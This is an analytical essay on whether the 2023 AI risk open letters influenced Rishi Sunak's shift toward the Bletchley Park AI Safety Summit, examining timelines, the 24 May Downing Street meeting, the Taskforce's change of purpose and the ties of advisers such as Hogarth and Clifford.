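# Did the 2023 AI risk letters shape Rishi Sunak's path to the Bletchley Park summit?

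## The two letters, British AI policy before them, and what "shaping" a decision means

In the spring of 2023, two groups of AI researchers and technology executives signed open letters warning of extreme risks from AI. Rishi Sunak, British prime minister since October 2022, was then pursuing a light-touch AI policy meant to attract business. By November 2023 he had hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site, and had founded an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models. Because the letters came first, they might seem to have changed his mind.

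The letters probably did not start the change in British AI policy, although the second one helped Sunak to explain it. Ministers had announced a new unit for large AI models before the first letter became public, and they never adopted the halt to AI training that its signatories wanted. Sunak discussed "existential threats" (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future) with the heads of three AI companies six days before the second letter appeared. Officials pointed to that letter when they announced the summit. It is harder to establish whether the letters also made Sunak move sooner than he otherwise would have.

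### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), here called the pause letter. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dates it 22 March 2023. Perrigo (2023) reported it for TIME a week later, on 29 March, in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. That week matters because the British government published its own AI policy on 29 March too.

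The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newly released model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for a range of government measures: new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, stressed that the pause would not affect most AI research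 or any products already on the market.

Elon Musk's signature made headlines, but the more interesting signatory for British policy is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who was working for Sunak within three months. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, lists him among the signatories, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

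The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the second letter, the extinction statement, on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They propose no law, pause or institution. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others shared the worry.

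Because the statement was short, a wider range of people could also sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed companies whose training runs the pause letter was meant to stop. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact to prevent fake signatures, which had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

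### The policy in place in March 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was Britain's starting point. It set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. The approach was to regulate the use of AI in particular settings, such as recruitment or medicine, rather than the underlying technology.

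That left open what to do about foundation models, the general-purpose systems trained on vast amounts of data that underlie products such as ChatGPT. The white paper acknowledged that they fit no single regulator's remit, but said "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" because doing so might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

In March 2023 the government knew of the existential risks from AI but treated them as remote. It planned a central unit to assess AI risks across the economy, and the "high impact but low probability" risks the unit would monitor included existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The government also asked the public for views on monitoring the computing power used to train a model, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

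The change to explain is therefore why the government gave extreme risks higher priority during 2023 and put money and diplomacy behind addressing them. Sunak did not replace light-touch regulation with strict regulation that year, and as late as October he was still promising not "to rush to regulate". As of 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, little of the change in priority was visible from outside the government. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* in the New Statesman, reported the new warning and described the government as "keenly light touch".

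### How Parliament and ministers received the pause letter

Members of both Houses submitted written questions about the pause letter on 30 March, and ministers answered on 17 April. The junior minister Paul Scully replied coolly for the technology department. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that people had questioned whether some signatures were genuine, that some researchers cited in the letter had apparently objected to it, and that it was not aimed at the British or any other government. The last point is only partly right, because the signatories addressed AI laboratories but also wanted governments to step in if the laboratories failed to act, and Scully did not respond to that.

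Scully went on to describe the government's planned risk unit as "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter, but he was matching an existing policy to a new demand. The plan for the unit was in the white paper, which came out on the day the letter became public. A command paper of that length takes months to prepare, so his remark is not a sign that the letter influenced the plan.

The question in the Lords was more ambitious. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, shows that the questioner asked what the government would do with partners on the UN Security Council to bring about a six-month pause. The Foreign Office repeated that the letter was not addressed to governments and agreed in general terms that countries should work together, but it offered no plan.

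Also on 17 April, Damian Collins, a Conservative MP and former chair of the Commons committee on digital policy, raised the letter in a debate on a data protection bill. Collins (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, mentioned Musk's signature and took the call for a pause as a sign that very sophisticated systems would soon make decisions faster than people could analyse them. He thought countries might consider moratoriums for military AI like those on chemical weapons. He also argued that companies must show that their systems are safe, and that users should not have to prove they had suffered harm.

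Ritchie and colleagues present that argument as an example of the letter's concerns reaching Parliament, but the speech itself is less closely tied to the letter. Collins used the letter as a topical opening for a case about online harms, with the white paper and the Online Safety Bill in mind. He led up to his point about the burden of proof by discussing Molly Russell, a teenager whose death he connected with content that a recommendation system had shown her. He did not ask for a halt to training civilian models.

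Others used it for the standing of its signatories. An article on PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site, cited Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to show that the people worrying about AI were not Luddites. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones attacked the white paper as "toothless exhortation", a complaint about weak regulation that did not depend on any letter. The Lords held a debate on advanced AI and its risks on 24 July, after Sunak had announced his summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

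The Cabinet discussed AI in the same week as the two written answers. Ministers agreed that the technology was transformative, that the public had to keep confidence in it, and that regulation should protect people without preventing innovation. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, gives this account and does not mention the pause letter. Nearly four weeks after the letter became public, the government wanted a balance close to the white paper's.

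### Timeline, March to November 2023

The later dates below come from official announcements, including the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) and *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| March, before the white paper | Ministers announce the Foundation Model Taskforce ("the Taskforce") |
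| 22 March (in the press on 29 March) | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper |
| 24 April | The Taskforce receives its first £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
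| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak speaks at the Royal Society and announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Delegations meet at Bletchley Park for the summit |
| November | The government turns the Taskforce into the Institute |

### Three senses of "shaping"

People who credit the letters with shaping Sunak's policy may mean that the letters prompted his decisions, justified them, or determined their content. A letter can do one of these without the others.

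Prompting is the most demanding claim. It means that without the letter, Sunak would not have taken a decision or would have taken it later. Good evidence would be an admission by Sunak or a close aide that the letter changed his mind, or a plan that officials drew up or brought forward in the days after publication. Evidence against the claim would be that officials were already working on the same step, or that people involved in the decision attributed it to something else, though insiders may overstate their own part. Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. The extinction statement cannot have prompted a meeting held six days earlier. It came eight days before the summit announcement, but this proves little either way because Sunak may have decided on a summit before he read it.

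Justification is much easier to check because it happens in public, when a minister cites the letter as a reason for acting. Scully distanced himself from the pause letter, but Sunak reposted the extinction statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Officials alluded to the statement in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, and Sunak (2023) quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. This does not show that the statement persuaded him, as politicians also quote sources in support of decisions they have already made. It may still have mattered by making an unusual policy easier to defend.

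The test for content compares what the signatories requested with what the government did. The pause letter suits this test because it made many specific demands. The extinction statement hardly does, because it could have contributed at most an emphasis on extinction and global action. A match is evidence of influence only if the idea was not already in circulation. For instance, the pause letter called for governments to track large pools of computing power, but the white paper had independently raised a version of that idea. Later British interest in computing power is therefore poor evidence of the letter's influence.

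### ChatGPT as a common cause

The letters may have preceded the British policy without causing it, because new AI models may have prompted both. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both the fall and the storm.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Sunak took office, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. The pause letter was plainly a response to this run of products, since it set its threshold at GPT-4 and cited early experiments with that model as evidence. In the Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper of March 2023, the UK government cited the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Google's rival, Bard, as its reasons for creating the Taskforce. The AI Council, an official advisory body, had already urged rapid action to build national capability in foundation models in a memo of December 2022,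 according to its paper *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023).

This is strong evidence that the government would have paid attention to advanced AI without the letters, but weaker evidence that it would have focused on safety. In March ministers wrote about the new models mainly as an opportunity, and the Taskforce's first job was to advance British capability. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed ministers, the alarm showed only in May and June, and ChatGPT's launch the previous November does not by itself explain the delay. Ministers may have needed time to absorb the implications of GPT-4. Politicians elsewhere were also responding to AI in those months. The G7 leaders discussed a shared approach at Hiroshima in May, and the European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its draft AI law in June. This is consistent with the new models being a common cause, though the letters could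 have influenced those politicians too.

A common cause does not rule out the letters' influence either. ChatGPT may have alarmed the signatories, whose letters then alarmed ministers. The extinction statement's influence is especially hard to isolate, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei both signed it and spoke to Sunak in person. They could have given him the same warning on 24 May even if nobody had drafted the statement.

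## Did the letters prompt Sunak to act? The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023 and the decision to hold a summit

Sunak has since said that his meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei led to the summit, so it is the best test of whether either letter prompted him to act. Accounts of the meeting conflict over who raised the dangers of AI and whether Britain was already planning a summit, but they suggest that the idea of a summit came before the extinction statement was published. The pause letter appeared early enough to have influenced Sunak, but he and his summit representative have given other reasons for the decision.

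### Three accounts of the meeting

On the evening of 24 May the UK government published a joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, also attended the meeting. The participants discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but the statement does not identify who raised them. They also discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering and ways for countries to cooperate. The executives made modest commitments to help the government keep its approach up to date and to work closely with the Taskforce. Sunak told them that Britain was well placed to lead international discussion of AI safety, but the statement does not mention a summit.

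TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) later gave a fuller account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, he also invited them to a summit that Britain was planning to host in November.

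Sunak remembers it the other way round. In "AI's Mythos Moment", a 2026 episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*, the host, Brad Smith of Microsoft, asked him what had inspired the summit. Sunak replied that the three executives had come to Downing Street to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about this overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this", proposing a dedicated forum for world leaders. He did not mention either letter in his answer.

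Both accounts are imperfect evidence. TIME's sources are anonymous, and the article came out twenty months after the meeting. Sunak was speaking three years after it, and he now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, which may make him more willing to credit AI companies with a responsible warning. He also dates his push for a summit only loosely, to "early '23". But he is unlikely to have confused this meeting with another, because the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, which concerns his job with the company, records that he met Anthropic only once as prime minister, apart from possible encounters at large events.

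Sunak's version has some support from well before he took that job. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, answered MPs' questions a week after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford said Sunak had seen that AI systems already had capabilities that "surprised their creators" and that companies would release far more powerful ones in 2024. The point about surprise is very close to what Sunak says the executives told him. Clifford did not cite the letters as a reason. But he was probably passing on what others had told him, because he told ChinaTalk, a technology policy publication, that he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks.

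The two versions of the conversation are partly compatible. Sunak may have asked about the risks and then found the answers alarming. He had reason to ask, since LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) reports that he was promising "guardrails" for AI on 18 May. The threats he was being asked about then were more ordinary, such as lost jobs and disinformation. The versions are harder to reconcile on the summit, because TIME describes it as already planned and Sunak says he proposed it the next day.

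### The problem of dates

TIME's account gives one of the letters a role in Sunak's thinking. But the declaration it describes closely resembles the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety did not release until 30 May. Sunak had not seen that statement on 24 May and could not have asked about it then, so the account needs some explanation.

Sunak may have seen an early copy of the statement. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first shared it privately with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. The three executives could therefore have signed by 24 May, and someone could have sent the text to Downing Street. If so, the statement may have influenced Sunak in private, and its public release date would be weak evidence against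 that influence. But Roose does not mention anyone in government among the early readers.

Alternatively, TIME's sources may have merged two events. The executives' signatures were well known by the time the article appeared, and the sources could easily have attached a later question about them to a famous meeting. In that case, the extinction statement played no part in the 24 May meeting, and the talk of existential threats had some other origin. Sunak might still have raised the risks himself, because that part of the story does not depend on the statement.

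Sunak may also have been asking about a different warning. The pause letter is a poor candidate, since few people at the leading AI companies had signed it. A blog post by Altman and two other OpenAI executives fits the date better. Roose notes that they published it in the week of the meeting. The post proposed an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Sunak meant this post, a company had influenced him directly and neither letter was involved. But TIME's sources remember a declaration that all of the visitors had signed, and Hassabis and Amodei did not write the post.

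That makes a different warning the least likely explanation, but the available evidence does not show whether Sunak had an early copy of the extinction statement or the sources merged two events. The dates of the executives' signatures or a Downing Street briefing note from that week could help settle this. Even an early copy would not prove that the statement led to the summit. If Britain was already planning a summit when Sunak asked his question, as TIME reports, the statement could have prompted it only if he had read it before the planning began.

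### The case for the pause letter

The pause letter, by contrast, had already been in the news for eight weeks when the executives visited Downing Street. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to lead the European Parliament's work on AI, thought it marked the turning point. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), he argued that Sunak only really began sounding the alarm after the letter, and that until then everyone in Britain, in Parliament and in government alike, had been "asleep at the wheel".

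Tudorache's claim was about the order of events, and it supports a claim about cause only if one accepts several further assumptions.

One premise of the argument is that the government was not already concerned. This is broadly right about its priorities, since the white paper treated existential risk as improbable, but "asleep" is too strong. Ministers had announced the Taskforce before the letter appeared. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman, that AI researchers and executives had also begun to warn the government in person. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch, Hinton told a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing voice deepfake. Dunn does not give exact dates, so the meeting with Altman may have come before or after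 the letter.

The second premise, that Sunak's attitude changed after the letter came out, is true, but the change was slow. Seven weeks passed between the first press reports of the letter and his promise of guardrails, and during that time his ministers gave Parliament cool answers about it. He may have been worried in private before he spoke in public. Still, if the letter had alarmed Downing Street, there would probably have been some sign of it in April.

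The argument's weakest assumption is that nothing else in those weeks can explain the change. ChatGPT was spreading quickly. In early May Hinton resigned from Google so he could speak freely about the risks. That month President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of AI companies at the White House, and Altman then asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation, warning that the technology could "go quite wrong". BT, the British telecoms company, announced that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI. The G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima days before Sunak met the executives.

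These events were more recent than the pause letter, and at least one journalist considered them more relevant. Blewett (2023) reported on the Downing Street meeting for the Independent that evening, in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, and wrote that Sunak had been "hardening his tone". He mentioned ChatGPT, the BT job cuts and Hinton's resignation as background, but not the letter.

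Finally, for the letter to have prompted Sunak to act, it must have reached him or someone he listened to, and carried weight with them. Hogarth had signed it, but Sunak did not appoint him until after announcing the summit. Tudorache was watching from Brussels and was not in a position to show that the letter had this influence. He also had some interest in portraying Britain as a latecomer, because he had spent years on a law that the British government was presenting as a model to avoid. In the same interview he complained that it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it".

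It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the pause letter contributed to a general change of mood, and that Sunak responded to that mood. The signatories may have made extreme risks a respectable subject, so that journalists and politicians took Hinton's resignation more seriously a month later. STV News still mentioned the letter at the end of May, in its report on the extinction statement. This account is plausible, but it is very difficult to say how different the mood would have been without the letter.

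### From the extinction statement to the summit announcement

Sunak reposted the extinction statement on the day it appeared. He also told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure people who were worried by it. STV News reported that he pointed to his talks with other leaders at the G7 and to his meeting with the executives the week before. He would raise AI with Biden in Washington the following week. He thought that Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries.

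Sunak presented the statement as a source of public worry that his government had begun to address. To reassure people, he cited only actions already taken or scheduled, and he announced no new step in response.

A newspaper report from three days earlier is stronger evidence, because it does not rely on later memory. In *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI*, published in the Daily Mail on 27 May, Churchill (2023) wrote that Sunak believed his own white paper was out of date and was planning a rapid overhaul of the rules. Conservative MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit on AI, and he had just discussed an international agency for AI with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The extinction statement was not yet public, so it cannot have introduced the idea of a summit at Westminster.

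The extinction statement might still have hurried Sunak. He announced the summit the week after it was published, and some observers linked the two. Verdict, a technology news site, described a "hasty reversal" that followed the G7 discussions and the statement. But Sunak's trip to Washington explains the timing of the announcement at least as well. He sought Biden's backing for the summit during the visit, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) took this as a sign of Britain's status as a junior partner.

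The South China Morning Post reported that the announcement came out the day before Sunak and Biden met. A prime minister would be unlikely to announce such an event in Washington without first sounding out the White House, so some of the preparation probably took place in late May or the first days of June. That left little time for the statement to change the schedule, though it could have done so.

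The statement's role in the public case for the summit is much clearer. In its announcement, the UK government cited the experts' warning of "last week" before mentioning the G7 talks or the Downing Street meeting. On 12 June, Sunak (2023) made the same argument in *PM London Tech Week speech*, telling technology companies that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. He then compared the planned summit to the COP climate conferences.

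### Whose idea was the summit?

According to Ritchie and colleagues, the proposal came from the three company executives, who argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. In Sunak's account, the executives brought the warning and he thought of the forum. According to TIME, Downing Street already had a plan and the executives only received an invitation.

TIME's version probably includes some hindsight. Two weeks after the meeting, officials were still giving the date only as "this autumn", so Sunak is unlikely to have invited anyone to a November summit on 24 May. He recalls that people in government were nervous about organising an unprecedented event in six months. That sounds more like a decision imposed from the top than a plan officials had ready, although his account also flatters him.

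The idea dates back to at least 2018, when the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence suggested that Britain convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the executives' argument echoed this proposal, but they do not show that anyone in Downing Street took the idea from it. The committee also wanted a different kind of summit, one where countries would discuss the ethical use of AI. It considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

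The Lords' proposal shows that the idea of Britain as a host did not depend on open letters or AI companies, but no government acted on it for five years. By late May 2023 Conservative MPs were asking for a summit, and the companies may have been too. Neither letter included that request. If the letters influenced the decision, they did so by making the subject seem urgent.

### What Britain stood to gain

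Sunak had reasons to host a summit that had little to do with the danger of extinction. Productivity growth was low, business investment was stagnant, and he was looking to technology for growth. In the June announcement, officials said the AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. They also welcomed new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American software company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work in Britain. Sunak said at London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, in a speech that was mainly about attracting technology businesses.

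Brexit also gave him a diplomatic motive. The South China Morning Post reported that officials claimed leaving the EU allowed Britain to act faster on AI, and that Sunak was pitching for a future global regulator to be based in London. Clifford told ChinaTalk that Sunak saw limited time to act and thought Britain was nimble enough to do so.

These motives explain why Britain would want to host an AI summit, but not obviously why the summit should concern extreme risks. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. Critics in the same article suspected that he chose it because talk of distant dangers would please technology companies and draw attention away from laws against present harms. White was defending his government's policy and the critics were attacking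 it, but on either account Sunak could have chosen the subject without being persuaded by the letters.

The electoral motive is less convincing. Sunak was unpopular and had to call an election by January 2025, and ITPro Today reported that people saw his AI policy as an attempt to improve his image. But a summit on a technical subject was an uncertain way to improve it. A week before the event, Gill wrote for the Institute for Government that the summit had been criticised for its short guest list and "doom-laden focus", and that it was struggling to get world leaders to commit. Sunak responded with a major speech on AI. He may have hoped to look like a statesman, but a prime minister thinking mainly of votes would have had good reason to play the summit down by then.

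National interest also does not explain the timing. Britain had already left the EU and needed economic growth in March 2023, when the government gave extreme risks little attention. Something more recent must have made those risks look like a subject on which Britain could lead. The executives' visit is the best documented candidate, because Sunak names it and the joint statement confirms that he and the executives discussed existential threats.

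## Advisers, AI companies and effective altruists as channels of influence

Several journalists and campaigners have argued that the British government responded to technology investors who advised it, AI companies with access to ministers, and effective altruists, rather than to the letters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its members treat AI as a leading existential risk. The Taskforce is a good test of the argument because ministers created it to strengthen Britain's AI capability and about three months later refocused it on safety, under a chair who had signed the pause letter.

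### How the Taskforce changed its purpose

In December 2022, the government's advisers called for national capability in large AI models. They worried about dependence on foreign firms, writing in the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) that Britain risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". They also listed dangers such as disinformation, cyberattacks and biased output, but not extinction.

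Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023, in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. *AI Foundation Models*, a report by the UK competition regulator (CMA), notes that the Chancellor also referred to it in that month's Budget. The pause letter came about a week later. At that stage the UK government wanted "sovereign capability" from the Taskforce, not safety research. The letter therefore cannot explain why the Taskforce was created, only, at most, why its purpose changed.

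In April the government's aims became more mixed. Ministers planned to spend the first £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, with pilots within six months. But the government also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said safety and reliability were the greatest capability the country could develop.

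With this language, ministers probably had dependable products in mind rather than the pause letter, because they presented safety as a way to win public trust so that people and businesses would adopt AI. The government's own advisers were one source of the idea of testing models. That month, the AI Council also recommended a "proving ground" where experts would test foundation models before deployment.

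On 24 May, the day Sunak met the AI executives, Scully still told Parliament that the Taskforce was "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" in AI. His officials had largely reused the April announcement, so his answer is weak evidence of what Downing Street was planning. On 18 June, the government named Hogarth as chair and made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. By then, AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

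The publicly stated purpose therefore changed in less than four weeks, a period that included both the extinction statement and the summit announcement. The pause letter came much earlier. The decision to hold a summit may explain the change better than either letter, because a host government needed its own experts on the subject.

The change affected hiring and spending as well as wording. Hogarth described it to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September, in evidence published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He had so far spent the money mainly on recruiting researchers. When he arrived, the only person he found in the technology department with a background in machine learning was the technology secretary's special adviser. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with experience of the most advanced models. The government had just renamed the unit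 the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it became the Institute in November, as Donelan (2023) told the committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

Later that month the Communications and Digital Committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the government had shifted its emphasis to safety after the white paper, and he acknowledged that it had. One of his officials, Lizzie Greenhalgh, said that the AI Council and others had driven the creation of the Taskforce and had been instrumental in the government's later response, including the summit.

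Greenhalgh's account fits the events of March better than those of June. On 6 June, the day before Sunak announced the summit, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, wrote to Donelan's successor, Chloe Smith. Lawrence (2023) warned her against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" and urged the government to focus on helping existing regulators. Greenhalgh also had a reason to be generous to the council, since peers were complaining that the government had disbanded it and let people think it had failed. Even if advisers did change the policy, that would not explain why ministers listened to some of them and not to others.

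### Ian Hogarth's views and investments

Hogarth is the most direct link between the pause letter and the government. In April 2023 he argued in a Financial Times essay against the race to build artificial general intelligence. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wrote that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He urged companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and invest more in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

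A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Hogarth's essay in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, and thought it got "a lot of things right". This shows that Hogarth and effective altruists had common ground, but not that he belonged to the movement. He was not hostile to AI either. In the essay, he recalled his sister, a doctor who died of a brain tumour, and said he understood why people wanted to believe in the technology's promise.

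Hogarth had also invested in AI companies. The technology department (DSIT)'s register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four holdings within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with his shares in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope. The department fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023 so that he would not profit from events after his appointment. He also gave up any personal gain from Stability AI.

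The agreement also barred him from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and from sharing confidential information with outsiders. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope. The post was unpaid, and he told the Lords committee that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take it.

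The public knew less than this at the time. In October 2023 the department's top civil servant, Munby (2023), refused to publish the signed agreement because it was commercially sensitive. Critics writing that month had only an outline of its terms.

The agreement dealt with Hogarth's financial interests, but a person can sell shares in Anthropic and still think about AI much as its founders do. It is also hard to say which policy his investments would have led him to prefer. In June the government had mentioned holdings both in companies that built foundation models and in companies that made safety tools for them. Strict rules might have hurt the model builders and helped the toolmakers.

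### Matt Clifford and the technology investors

Clifford began advising the government before Hogarth did. Tech Monitor reported in March that he would chair the Taskforce, and in April ministers asked him to advise on its development while they looked for a permanent chair. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, he helped design the Taskforce in spring 2023 and later led the negotiations at the summit. He already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies.

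Some of these relationships involved money. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that backs people who want to start technology businesses. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reports that Entrepreneur First raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, who had also invested in 2017. Clifford took a sabbatical from the company to work for Sunak.

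DSIT published Clifford's declaration of interests only in October 2024, after a freedom of information request. The request, reproduced in DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024), described Clifford as a shareholder in Faculty, the company in which Hogarth had sold his shares. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had worked on the AI Council's April briefing, and the government quoted him welcoming the £100 million. A small circle of British technology businesspeople was therefore close to AI policy throughout the spring. Their known ties are more to one another and to DeepMind than to effective altruism.

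Clifford made his own case for the summit in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, published in The House days before the summit opened. He wrote that nobody, including the companies, knew what the next models would be able to do, and that governments could not let companies "mark their own homework". Hogarth had used the same image in September, and Ritchie and colleagues quote Sunak using it in his October speech. It is a common British expression, but the repetition suggests that the advisers helped supply the prime minister's arguments.

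It is less clear whether Clifford also persuaded Sunak to change course. Clifford was already there in March and April, when the Taskforce focused mainly on national capability, so his presence alone cannot explain why its purpose changed in June. He may have become more worried, or Sunak may have become more willing to listen, but something else must have happened between April and June to cause either change.

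### What Politico and the Citizens reported

In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's article *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. According to Byline Times, Clarke outlined concerns about these people's influence on Sunak's agenda and about the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit working with the Taskforce. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the article to support a broader complaint that talk of existential risk has often drawn attention away from harms AI companies already cause. That complaint is about the policy's effects and could be right whoever persuaded Sunak to adopt it.

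The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the Taskforce's members in October, and Byline Times published a version of its findings. Some of the findings concern Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker associated with effective altruism, and others concern FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist.

| Person | Role | Ties that the Citizens reported |
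|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | DeepMind founders invested in his company |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board member | Google gave his research institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants from 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board member | He worked at OpenAI until 2021, and was advising Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He is a director of Ought, which received $5 million from an FTX fund |
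| David Krueger | Researcher | He received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, and helped Mila to obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy |

Christiano, one of the Taskforce's advisers, also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, one of its technical partners. That overlap is a fair reason to ask how officials chose the partners. The Citizens added that the center's advisers included Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy and sharing a home with Christiano at the time of the OpenAI grant.

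The investigators wrote in Byline Times that the group "risks being unduly influenced by private interests". The Citizens went further in a longer version, saying the members' backgrounds made it clear that existential risks were on the summit's agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

The ties the Citizens found justify the first conclusion but not the second. Hogarth recruited his researchers and most of the advisory board over the summer, after Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety and the government had given the Taskforce its new purpose. Bengio, Christiano and Krueger therefore cannot have used their posts to bring about those decisions. Their appointments are better evidence of what the government had already decided. They could have influenced ministers informally before then, but the Citizens did not identify any meeting or advice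 through which they did so.

Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) makes the bluntest criticism, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with the help of billionaires' money. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has since made a similar charge about the American debate, calling Open Philanthropy's grants "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) also quoted a defence of the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

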